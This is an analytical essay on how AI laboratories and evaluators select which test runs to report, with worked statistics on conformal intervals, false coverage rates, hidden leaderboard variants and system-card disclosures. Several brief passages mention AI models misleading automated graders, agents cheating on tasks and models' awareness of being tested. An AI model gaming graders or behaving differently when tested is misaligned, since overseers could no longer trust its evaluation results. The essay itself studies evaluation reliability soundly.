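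A laboratory could exploit this variation by recalibrating several times and keeping the narrowest intervals. If it drew five separate sets of 19 flagged runs and used the one with the smallest maximum gap, average coverage would fall from 95% to 89%. Each of the five calibrations would be valid by itself, and a reader who saw only the chosen one could not tell that it had been selected. Papamichalis and colleagues propose rounding the width up to the next point on a grid that the parties fix in advance. With enough data, repeated calibrations then usually give identical intervals, so a laboratory would gain little by recalibrating.

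### Reporting only informative intervals

So far the laboratory has used the automated score to choose which runs to report. It could instead build a prediction interval for every run and publish only the intervals that support a clear conclusion, for example that the expert score will be above 15%. This is a severe form of selection, because an interval that is too high is more likely to be published. Jin and Ren cite a drug-discovery analysis of compounds whose prediction set contained only the label "active". The nominal error rate was 1%, but more than 30% of these predictions were wrong.

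Selecting intervals because they are narrow can also reduce their coverage. In the hospital data, Jin and Ren selected patients whose preliminary interval for length of stay spanned five days or less. These intervals missed the actual stay too often, and JOMI restored the stated coverage by widening them. However, an adjusted interval may no longer meet the condition used to select it. For example, a laboratory might select a run because its interval was wholly above 15%, then have to publish an adjusted interval that starts at 10%.

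Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, avoid this by choosing the runs and the confidence level together. They call an interval informative if it meets a condition set in advance, such as lying above a threshold or being shorter than a given length. Any shorter interval inside an informative one must also count as informative. Their procedure, InfoSP, amounts to the following steps:

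1. Build an ordinary 95% conformal interval for each of the m new runs and keep the informative ones.
2. Count the runs that remain, and rebuild their intervals at level 1 − count × q/m.
3. Drop any run whose wider interval is no longer informative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more runs drop out, then report those that remain.

Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 past runs and wants to report only intervals wholly above 15%. At the 95% level the gap is 8 points, and only two of the 40 new runs qualify, those with 24 and 35 successes. Their intervals are 16–32% and 27–43%. Because two of 40 runs qualify, the level must rise to 99.75%. If the gap at that level is 17 points, the intervals widen to 7–41% and 18–52%, and only the second still qualifies. With one run left out of 40, the level must rise to 99.875%. If the gap is then 19 points, the remaining interval is 16–54%, which is still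 above 15%, so the laboratory reports it. With only 199 past runs, the intervals at 99.75% would have been infinite and the laboratory would have reported nothing.

Gazin and colleagues proved that this keeps the FCR at or below q when the past and new cases are exchangeable, even though the calibration set helps to decide which runs are reported. If the reported intervals lie wholly above 15%, the interval for any run whose expert score turns out to be 15% or lower has missed, so the expected share of reported runs that fail to exceed 15% is also at most q.

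InfoSP can be very conservative when few runs qualify. A second version, InfoSCOP, uses part of the calibration set to build a screen that removes runs unlikely to produce informative intervals. It applies this screen to the rest of the calibration set and to the new runs, then applies InfoSP to the runs that remain. If the screen left five new runs in the example, reporting two of them would require a level of 98% instead of 99.75%. Screening also shrinks the calibration set, which matters to a laboratory that has few graded runs.

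Two methods from 2026 aim to report more results under the same limit. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets*, first assign each case an informative set, then score how far that set can be trusted, and report the cases with the strongest evidence. They illustrate the difference with 30 images that belong to one of three classes, where a prediction is informative if it rules out at least one class. The permitted error rate is 10%:

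| Method | Predictions reported | Still informative | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 21 | 21 | 3 |
| JOMI | 21 | 16 | 2 |
| InfoSP | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| New method (SCIP) | 21 | 21 | 2 |

A single set of 30 images is weak evidence about error rates, but Li and colleagues also prove that their method controls the FCR and report similar results in larger simulations. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for jointly choosing which cases to report and which prediction set to give for each. The method starts from the best policy for an analyst who knows the true probability of every outcome, replaces those probabilities with estimates, and uses the calibration set to keep the FCR within its limit. The experiments cover classification. To apply the method to numerical results such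 as expert scores, the analyst would have to choose from a finite list of possible intervals.

A laboratory may care how far an expert score falls outside an interval, as well as whether it does. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives a method for limiting the average loss among the predictions a user relies on, where the loss can be any quantity with a known maximum. If the loss is the gap between the automated and expert scores, a laboratory could release automated scores only for a group of runs whose expected average gap was below, say, 5 points. Readers would then have a limit on the average error instead of an interval for each run.

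### Can runs of older models stand in for a new one?

All these methods assume that past cases are a fair guide to new ones. This is the weakest part of the argument for a laboratory, because its past runs come mostly from older models and it tests new models because it expects them to behave differently. A new model might write more persuasive wrong answers that an automated grader accepts, or find correct solutions that the grader marks as wrong. Either would change the gap between the automated and expert scores. Restricting the calibration set to flagged runs does not solve this, since flagged runs of old and new models can still differ.

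Even moderate changes in the gaps can reduce an interval's coverage well below 95%. Suppose the gaps for older models follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the laboratory has enough of them to build an accurate 95% interval. If the gaps for the new model are 50% more spread out, the interval will contain the expert score only 81% of the time. If the spread is unchanged but the grader overstates the new model's score by one standard deviation on average, the interval will contain the expert score 83% of the time.

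The closest direct evidence concerns changes in how a model is run. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined what happens when the configuration used for calibration differs from the one used later, across eight language models, four benchmarks and 12 configurations. The effects were large and inconsistent across models and datasets, which makes it hard to choose a safety margin in advance. Replacing the model could plausibly cause a larger change, although the audit did not test that.

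The cleanest remedy is to recalibrate for each model. *C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal prediction during language model training, does this for successive saved versions. Its guarantee applies to each version separately, with calibration examples processed by that version. A laboratory using this approach would need 19 flagged and expert-graded runs of the new model before publishing a finite 95% interval for the next such run. In the running example, only four of 40 runs were flagged.

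Pooling runs from several older models gives a larger calibration set, but many runs from a few models give limited information about a new one. If 19 flagged runs all come from two models, they show how the automated grader treats those two, but it may treat a third differently. The laboratory could instead treat the models as the exchangeable cases and use one flagged run from each. It would then need 19 past models with a flagged run, and steady progress between generations would still violate the assumption that the models' order carries no information.

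Reweighting past cases can help under covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes but the relationship between the known information and the later result stays the same. For example, new models might have higher automated scores than old ones, while an automated score of 30% still implies the same range of expert scores. The laboratory could then give more weight to past runs that resemble the new ones. Bai and Jin extend their method to covariate shift. Reweighting cannot correct for a change in the relationship itself, which could happen if a new model is better at misleading the grader.

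The laboratory can check its intervals once the expert scores arrive, but a few reports are a weak test. If the true coverage for a new model were 80% instead of 95%, and misses were independent, there would be a 41% chance that four published intervals all contained their expert scores.

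## What do AI laboratories disclose about how results were selected?

The adjustments described so far require a laboratory to disclose the number of candidate runs and the selection rule. There is no clear public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind publishes only flagged runs, as the laboratory in the running example does, and all three publish some results that would not raise an alarm. Results can still go missing if a laboratory leaves individual attempts out of a chart, stops using a test, publishes nothing about a model or redacts part of a document. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, and practice at the other two laboratories may differ.

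### Five tests in one system card

A system card is the document that a laboratory publishes with a new model to describe its tests of the model and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms, and Mythos has fewer safeguards. The card includes five automated tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic sets at least one threshold of "notable capability" for each test.

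| Test | Attempts per model | Interval or spread | Setups | Threshold | Results included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology (two tasks) | Not given | None given in the text | One | Score above 0.80 | One score per task |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Not given | 95% bootstrap interval | Two versions of the test | Experts' average score, 0.221 | Mean of all trials |
| DNA synthesis screening evasion | Not given | 95% bootstrap interval | Several methods | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens by at least one method | Mean of all trials |
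| RNA sequence design | 8 | Range of scores | Two, with and without earlier reports to learn from | Mean above the 75th percentile of human participants, and a higher one at the top participant | Means, and individual attempts that reached the human median |
| Prediction of virus shell assembly | 8 in each setup | Spread of the eight scores | Five sets of resources | Mean above that of a standard protein model | All eight attempts |

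The published results fall on both sides of the thresholds. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long virology tasks and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, all above their thresholds. On the DNA screening test, it met all five criteria for only one of the 10 pathogens, far below the threshold. A rule of publishing only results that cross the threshold would have left this one out of the table. Anthropic included it, even though it plans to retire the test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work.

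If results are published whether or not they cross a threshold, the threshold does not lower the coverage of their intervals, but Bowyer and colleagues' warning about bootstrap intervals in small tests still applies.

Readers most need the number of attempts when a score is close to a threshold. The score of 0.81 on the first virology task is 0.01 above the threshold of 0.80. If it were a success rate from 100 independent attempts, its 95% interval would run from 0.73 to 0.89, and a repeat test could easily fall below 0.80. With far more attempts, the same score would be good evidence that the true value was above the threshold.

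For the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic disclosed that it had changed the test's software and gave scores from both versions for two earlier models. Claude Mythos 5 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on the updated version (0.59 to 0.55) but lower on the older one (0.56 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. If it had published scores from only one version, readers would not have known that the ranking depended on the version used.

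### How many snapshots were tested?

Laboratories save versions of a model, called snapshots, as they train it. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots, then judges the model's risk from the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to that version. The card does not give the number of snapshots.

Anthropic's report is also inconsistent about which snapshots produced the published scores. In the summary of findings, Anthropic writes that all the risk evaluations used the final snapshot. In the detailed description, it writes that several scores on the tests for known biological weapons came from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which had no safeguards. Anthropic used this snapshot because refusals could lower the scores and hide what the model could do.

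A laboratory that tests several snapshots can avoid selection bias by deciding in advance which one to report, such as the final snapshot, or the helpful-only snapshot for tests that the model might refuse. If it instead publishes the higher of two scores, that score will tend to be too high (the winner's curse). For two snapshots with the same true success rate, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. With a true rate of 80% and 100 attempts each, that is 2.3 percentage points, more than the margin by which Mythos 5.1 crossed the first virology threshold. The card contains no sign that Anthropic chose scores in this way.

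### Attempts missing from a chart

The RNA test comes closest to the problem of publishing only high scores. The model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score highly. Each attempt is scored separately, so it counts as a run. Anthropic made eight attempts with each model and compared the results with those of 57 human participants. Its chart of individual attempts omits the points for attempts that scored below the human median.

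This is a selection rule with a threshold, but Anthropic states the rule and the number of attempts, so a reader can count the points and work out how many are missing. Another panel gives the range of scores for each model, which should show the worst attempt's score.

The chart also marks each model's mean, but the caption does not make clear whether that mean includes the missing attempts. Leaving them out could greatly inflate a weak model's mean. If a model's scores followed a bell curve centred on the human median, the mean of the displayed attempts alone would be 0.8 standard deviations too high. The difference would be very small for a model whose attempts nearly all beat the median.

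Anthropic also highlights one Mythos 5.1 attempt that predicted scores better than the top human participant. This attempt was the best of eight, so it is a selected result. If the model's scores followed the same distribution as those of the 57 human participants, the highest of the 65 scores would belong to the model with probability 8/65, or 12%. With a single attempt, the probability would be 1/58, or 1.7%. Anthropic's formal thresholds avoid this problem because they depend on the mean of the eight attempts.

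ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic ran five trials on each of 41 flaws in two setups, 410 in total. One of the benchmark's measures uses only three trials per flaw, picked at random, which makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

### Tests that laboratories drop or replace

A laboratory also selects results when it decides which tests to run. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the highest human scores on many of them. This is nearly the reverse of flagged-only reporting, since the company stopped using the tests after models had passed the threshold. Anthropic also says it may skip costly human trials for models that are not at the frontier. Both decisions come before the new model's results, so they do not distort the intervals Anthropic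 publishes, but they affect the general impression readers form from the remaining tests.

Replacing a measure after seeing the results carries more risk. Beginning with the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added two measures to the RNA test because they showed differences between recent models more clearly. Those models' differences on the new measures may partly reflect luck, because Anthropic chose the measures partly because of those differences. Mythos 5.1's scores are new data and do not have this problem. Anthropic kept the original measures for its thresholds, so the change could not affect whether Mythos 5.1 crossed a threshold.

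Some claims cover only the tests that a laboratory chose to publish. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matches or beats two earlier models on all the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card". This wording does not show that Anthropic withheld unfavourable results, but a reader would need a full list of the tests it ran to know how many, if any, were left out.

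Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00 and an n of 46, apparently the number of benchmarks. Anthropic calculated the interval by fitting the index 100 times, each time to a random 80% of the benchmarks. If the index were a simple average and the benchmarks were a random sample, this method would give an interval half as wide as it should be, because any two 80% subsets share most of their benchmarks. The index uses a more complicated model, so the factor may differ. The interval also cannot show how the score would change if Anthropic had collected different benchmarks.

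### A crossed threshold is not a verdict

Anthropic runs a planned list of tests and treats a crossed threshold as one piece of evidence for a later human judgement, whereas in the running example crossing the threshold leads directly to publication. Mythos 5.1 crossed at least one threshold on each of its two tests related to novel biological weapons, but Anthropic concluded that it could not replace the scarce experts such work requires. The company relied heavily on experts who had worked with the model and found that it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

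A test of online influence campaigns had a similar outcome. A version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic published the score but called the result inconclusive, because the test appeared to be too easy for current models and used simulated people. These reasons may be sound, but such a judgement is hard to write as a selection rule. Only the published scores can have a false coverage rate, because the verdicts based on them have no intervals to adjust.

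### Which models get a report?

Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, so a model it tests but never releases gets no card. Its periodic risk reports partly fill this gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on unreleased models, which discusses two that Anthropic has no plans to release, Model 1 and Model 2.

Laboratories also use results from one version of a model to assess another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats the results for GPT-5.5 as a guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computation in parallel. OpenAI tests the Pro version separately where it thinks the extra computation could materially change the risk. This choice is based on expected risk rather than a score, so it does not create a winner's curse, but it can miss a danger that OpenAI did not expect.

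Anthropic likewise gives no cyber results for Fable 5.1. The model's safeguards pass cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic expects the two to score nearly the same. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, which better shows what the underlying model can do.

OpenAI and Google both publish reassuring findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. Readers can see from the number of tasks how many chances there were for a flag. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control separately, and one of its headline findings is that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research as a whole. These examples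 are evidence that neither company publishes only alarming conclusions, but they do not show how either company chooses among individual runs.

### Incidents found by searching

Incident reports are closer to flagged-only reporting, because ordinary runs produce no incident to report. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in connection with three security incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm there were no other incidents.

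How to read the total depends on the answer to the first of these questions. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about two per 100,000. But if all three happened in one type of test that accounted for 1,000 of the runs, the rate for that test would be three per 1,000, about 140 times as high. A large total can make a problem look rare if it includes many runs in which the problem was very unlikely to occur.

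A threshold can also hide information when a laboratory applies it to every case and publishes only the share above it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a ten-point scale to score how far the model's awareness of being tested affected its choices. It reported that 43% of test transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that confusing wording and incomplete results still leave the extent of this awareness unclear. Unlike a list of flagged cases, the share accounts for every transcript, but it doesn't show whether the other 57% mostly scored 1 (no sign of awareness) or 5 (just below the threshold).

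### Reasons for withholding results

Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) gives two reasons for redacting text: some passages would directly help people misuse AI, and others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic gave the same reasons in 2026 for redactions in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its February 2026 risk report lists in its contents an appendix that Anthropic redacted completely, including the title.

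The redactions affect some of the evidence for the public risk report's main conclusions. Anthropic cites internal measures as one reason for judging that Mythos 5.1 had not dramatically accelerated AI research, but it removed many of them from the report as too sensitive. Readers learn that these measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, but can't see how close the figures came to that threshold.

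Security is a stronger reason for redaction than commercial sensitivity, but it can also bias the public record. Details of a dangerous capability are most hazardous when the model really has it, so a laboratory that redacts for security is more likely to remove strong results than weak ones. Its models could then look less capable than they are, which is the opposite of the bias in the running example.

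Outside reviewers can check some material that the public cannot see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw all the redacted text in the 2025 pilot report, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 risk report, states that the reviewers had read five passages missing from the public version. They try to point out where private evidence influenced their conclusions.

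These reviews also have limits. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 used one source of information that METR could not disclose. In a note on its later, unpaid evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) explains that it drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers therefore know that METR accepted the wording, but they cannot see what, if anything, changed between drafts.

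In the post *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google had described many tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results. He thought Anthropic's much longer card was better, but wrote that it also left out results in several places. He was more favourable about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, where he credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Disclosing bad news is some evidence of candour, but readers can't tell from it how much other bad news there was.

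### Reporting standards and the law

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Several items on their checklist bear directly on selection:

- the exact version of the model tested
- the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty
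- representative statistics, such as the mean and the maximum
- results under alternative testing conditions
- the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability
- the findings that would prove the conclusions wrong, and whether the laboratory registered them in advance

The card for Mythos 5.1 reports these items incompletely. It gives thresholds for all five biological tests, but numbers of attempts for only two. The text gives no interval for the virology tasks, and the card's statements about snapshots conflict, so the exact version behind some scores is uncertain.

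Advance registration would help most with the false coverage rate, because a laboratory needs a fixed selection rule to calculate R-min. But the checklist mainly covers how to describe each reported test. It does not require a laboratory to list every test it ran or state its rule for leaving results out, so a laboratory could follow the checklist perfectly for four published tests without mentioning 36 others.

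McCaslin and colleagues point out that a laboratory can make a model look safer by reporting only results obtained with its safeguards on. They also cite evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on certain general benchmarks, and warn that safety testing could develop similar problems. Their examples from other industries include Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. In these cases the company had a reason to hide signs of danger, so the selection favoured reassuring results.

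When details are too dangerous to publish, the standard recommends that the laboratory give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in its report. The same arrangement could cover how results were selected. A reviewer could confirm, without revealing the tasks, that a laboratory had carried out 40 runs and reported every one that met a fixed rule. Readers would then know the total number of runs, which they need for the adjustment.

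The law requires some disclosure, but not details of how results were selected. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. It allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. A summary can be accurate without giving the number of runs or the rule for choosing among them. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers send a report on the model's risks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator may see results that the public does not. Anthropic uses a single internal framework to comply with both.

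### An evaluator that publishes every result

The company Gray Swan has a policy of not selecting results by score. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, researchers write tests of harmful behaviour and of safeguards, run each new model release on them and "publish every result". In early December 2026 the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which shows that an evaluator can publish all its scores without releasing its questions.

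A tracker that publishes every result may still not have run every test on every model. The tracker has results from 54 models for its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, but from only 20 for its test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. These gaps would bias the results only if the decision to run a test depended on how the model was likely to score, or had scored on a similar test.

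When an evaluator publishes every result, readers can see any selection that remains. Gray Swan's front page names the models that were hardest and easiest to break in its latest public competition, with success rates of 0.3% and 11.4% per attempt. These are the two extremes among 24 models, so ordinary 95% intervals around them would be too narrow. The page also gives the number of models, and the rule always picks two, so a reader with the underlying data could calculate the required level, 1 − 2 × .05/24, and use 99.6% intervals.

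## What can a reader conclude when the number of runs is hidden?

A reader who sees four flagged runs knows R but often not m, because published documents often omit it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, for example, does not give the number of snapshots tested. With 40 candidate runs, the FCR-adjusted interval for the run with 35 successes is 22–48%. If the laboratory had flagged the same four out of 400 runs, the interval would be 18–52%, which includes the 20% line.

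### What counts as a candidate run?

A run is a candidate if the laboratory would have reported it had its score been high enough. A trial run that the evaluators would have discarded whatever its score is not a candidate. This definition is easy to apply to a fixed list of tests, but evaluators often try several ways of running a test before settling on one. Suppose they test five snapshots of a model with three prompts, each with and without a tool for running code. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 runs of what a reader may regard as a single test, or 60 if they repeat each run with a second random seed.

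Rerunning an evaluation with a new seed changes only the sampling error. A new prompt, tool or model snapshot can also change the true success rate, so a higher score after such a change may be a real improvement. The Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment counts all these runs equally, but each confidence interval applies only to the setup used in that run.

Scores can differ greatly between setups. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups, all similar to ones evaluators use in practice. The setups differed in option order, prompt wording and scoring method. One model, gemma4-31b, scored 31% in one setup and 89% in another. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since a 95% interval for a score on 3,679 questions extends at most 1.6 percentage points each way.

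The choice of setup also affected which model came first. Four of the 12 models ranked first in at least one of the 26 setups. Two of them took first place in 24 setups between them, and the other two won once each, by one question and by three. The scoring method mattered most: whether the evaluator read the answer from the model's text or picked the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. If an evaluator tried all 26 setups and published only the best result for each model, a reader would see one of 26 results per model.

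### The break-even count

A reader who does not know m can still work out how large m would have to be to undermine a result. The FCR-adjusted interval widens as m/R, the number of candidates per reported run, increases. The break-even count is the value of m/R at which the interval reaches the threshold.

For the run with 35 successes, the standard error is 4.77 percentage points, so the score is 15/4.77 = 3.14 standard errors above 20%. A normally distributed error is at least this large, in either direction, with probability p = 0.00166. The adjusted interval leaves out a probability of Rq/m, so it reaches 20% when Rq/m = p. The break-even count is therefore

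m/R = q/p = 0.05/0.00166 ≈ 30.

The same calculation for other scores out of 100, measured against the 20% line, gives:

| Successes | Standard errors above 20% | Break-even candidates per reported run |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.9 | None (the unadjusted interval already includes 20%) |
| 30 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 35 | 3.1 | 30 |
| 38 | 3.7 | 240 |
| 40 | 4.1 | 1,100 |

A few more successes make a large difference. A score of 30 is no longer supported if the laboratory tested just two candidates for each one it reported, while a score of 40 could still be supported if it tested about a thousand. For the run with 24 successes, the number of hidden runs matters only if the score is compared with a lower line, such as 12%, where its break-even count is about 10.

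With four reported runs, a count of 30 allows 120 candidates in total, so the laboratory's 40 runs are well within the limit. This assumes that the reader knows the selection rule and that R-min equals R. The Bonferroni adjustment works for any selection rule, but its limit is about 30 candidates in total, however many runs the laboratory reports. The 40 runs would exceed that limit, and the interval for 35 successes would start at 19.6%.

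The break-even count is also sensitive to the interval formula, because it depends on a probability far out in the tail. For 35 successes, the normal approximation gives 30, Clopper–Pearson gives 74 and Wilson gives about 280. Clopper–Pearson is again the safest choice. A run with a true rate of exactly 20% has 35 or more successes only about once in 3,000 runs, so the normal approximation is too cautious here. The break-even count should be read as an order of magnitude. Ordinary trial and error with prompts could account for the result if the count is 2, but the laboratory would have needed an extensive search if it is 1,000.

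Knowing m exactly would not make every reported interval reliable. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which one candidate's true value was four standard errors above all the others, and applied the full Bonferroni adjustment to the interval for the highest score. The nominal 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when chance gave another candidate the highest score.

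### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented case of a hidden number of runs in AI testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Providers could test variants anonymously and did not have to publish every score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta tested another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for images, for a total of 43.

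Singh and colleagues could count the variants but could not see their private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. A provider that published only the higher score would have moved up the leaderboard without improving its model.

The intervals for the two copies overlap, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out, but a provider can still choose the luckier score. Each interval extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If the errors were independent, the highest of 27 scores for identical models would be about two standard errors too high on average, or just over 20 points.

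The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing quality, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain in the highest score, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulated spread in quality was arbitrary, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also argued that the bias shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model. New votes do remove this kind of bias, because they aren't used to choose the variant, but the older votes continue to inflate a combined score until the new ones outnumber them.

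The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets providers test several variants before release. If a provider tested a model anonymously, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the release. The policy does not require anyone to publish the number of variants tested.

A provider can also choose a different variant for each test. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In that case, several published scores may each be the best of a hidden set, and perhaps no single model achieved them all.

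### Sensitivity curves for hidden variants

The break-even count assumes that each hidden run is an independent chance of a lucky score. But variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so 27 variants offer fewer independent chances than 27 unrelated models. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how much difference this makes.

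They consider a provider that privately scores k variants and submits the best, which then beats a fixed competitor by some margin. They ask whether at least one variant is truly better than the competitor. The hardest case to rule out is one in which every variant is exactly as good as the competitor, so that luck alone produces the lead. If scores have normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1, and the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, the chance that the largest margin M exceeds t is

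P(M > t) = E[1 − Φ((t − G)/√(1 − ρ))^k].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and G is the part of the error common to all k margins, including the error in the competitor's score. Once G is fixed, the remaining errors are independent, so the chance that every margin stays below t is the chance that one margin does, raised to the power k. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one margin exceeds t, and the formula averages that chance over all values of G.

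If ρ is 1, the variants are statistical copies of each other and extra attempts bring no advantage. As ρ falls, the submitted model needs a larger lead. The following figures are for 27 variants and a one-sided 5% test, with a correlation of 0.5 between each variant and the competitor:

| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent variants |
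|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

Twenty-seven correlated variants have the same effect as roughly 5 to 19 independent ones, so even closely related variants raise the required lead considerably. That lead would be 1.64 standard errors with no hidden variants and 2.90 under a Bonferroni correction for 27.

A sensitivity curve applies this calculation to a published lead. For each assumed correlation, it gives the largest number of hidden variants for which the lead would still be significant. Yang and Chen compare the curve to Robert Rosenthal's 1979 file-drawer number, the number of unpublished null results needed to overturn a published finding. The curve does not estimate how many variants the provider tested.

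The curve uses the lowest correlation between any two variants because an average could mislead. If a family has 26 near-copies and one very different variant, its average correlation is high, but the different variant still gives a separate chance of a lucky score.

The correlation is also hard to measure. In one set of fine-tuned models, it was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the questions, but 0.46 for the score used in the ranking. That score gave equal weight to a mathematics test with 1,319 questions and a general knowledge test with 14,042. The mathematics test contributed 91% of the sampling variance, and the models' results on it were less alike. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in the knowledge test, rather than single questions, as the sampling units. A reader who knows only that the models are "similar" cannot tell which of these figures to use.

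### An audit of neighbouring ranks

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next-ranked model from another provider. Before any correction for hidden variants, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what the test required. The benchmarks could not separate such close competitors, so the 391 rankings may still be correct.

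Hidden variants could therefore change the verdict on only three claims. All three lost their support under the normal model with an assumed 27 variants and a minimum correlation of 0.56. But one of them fell outside the range where the model applies, and it was still supported after the Bonferroni correction.

The claim for first place shows what a sensitivity curve adds. The lead was 2.61 standard errors, comfortably above the usual 1.64. After allowing for uncertainty in the other quantities they had to estimate, Yang and Chen obtained these limits:

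| Assumed minimum correlation | Most hidden variants the claim can withstand |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 30 |

The claim would hold with 27 variants only if the minimum correlation were about 0.85 or higher. The model families that Yang and Chen measured on comparable scores had minimum correlations of at most 0.79, but the models in a private family could be more alike. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant with 27 variants after every adjustment in the main audit.

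These results hold only for a fixed set of variants. If a provider uses the scores of early variants to design later ones, the set itself depends on luck in the test, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### How large are selection effects on AI benchmarks?

The winner's curse inflates the top score on a leaderboard even if every provider submits only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on that sample, and compared the winner's score on it with the same model's score on the full benchmark. They used samples smaller than the benchmark (268 tasks instead of 500, for example) because the usual bootstrap can fail when models are nearly tied. They then scaled the average excess down to match the full number of tasks.

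The estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and exceeded 1 point on seven of the 14 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% |

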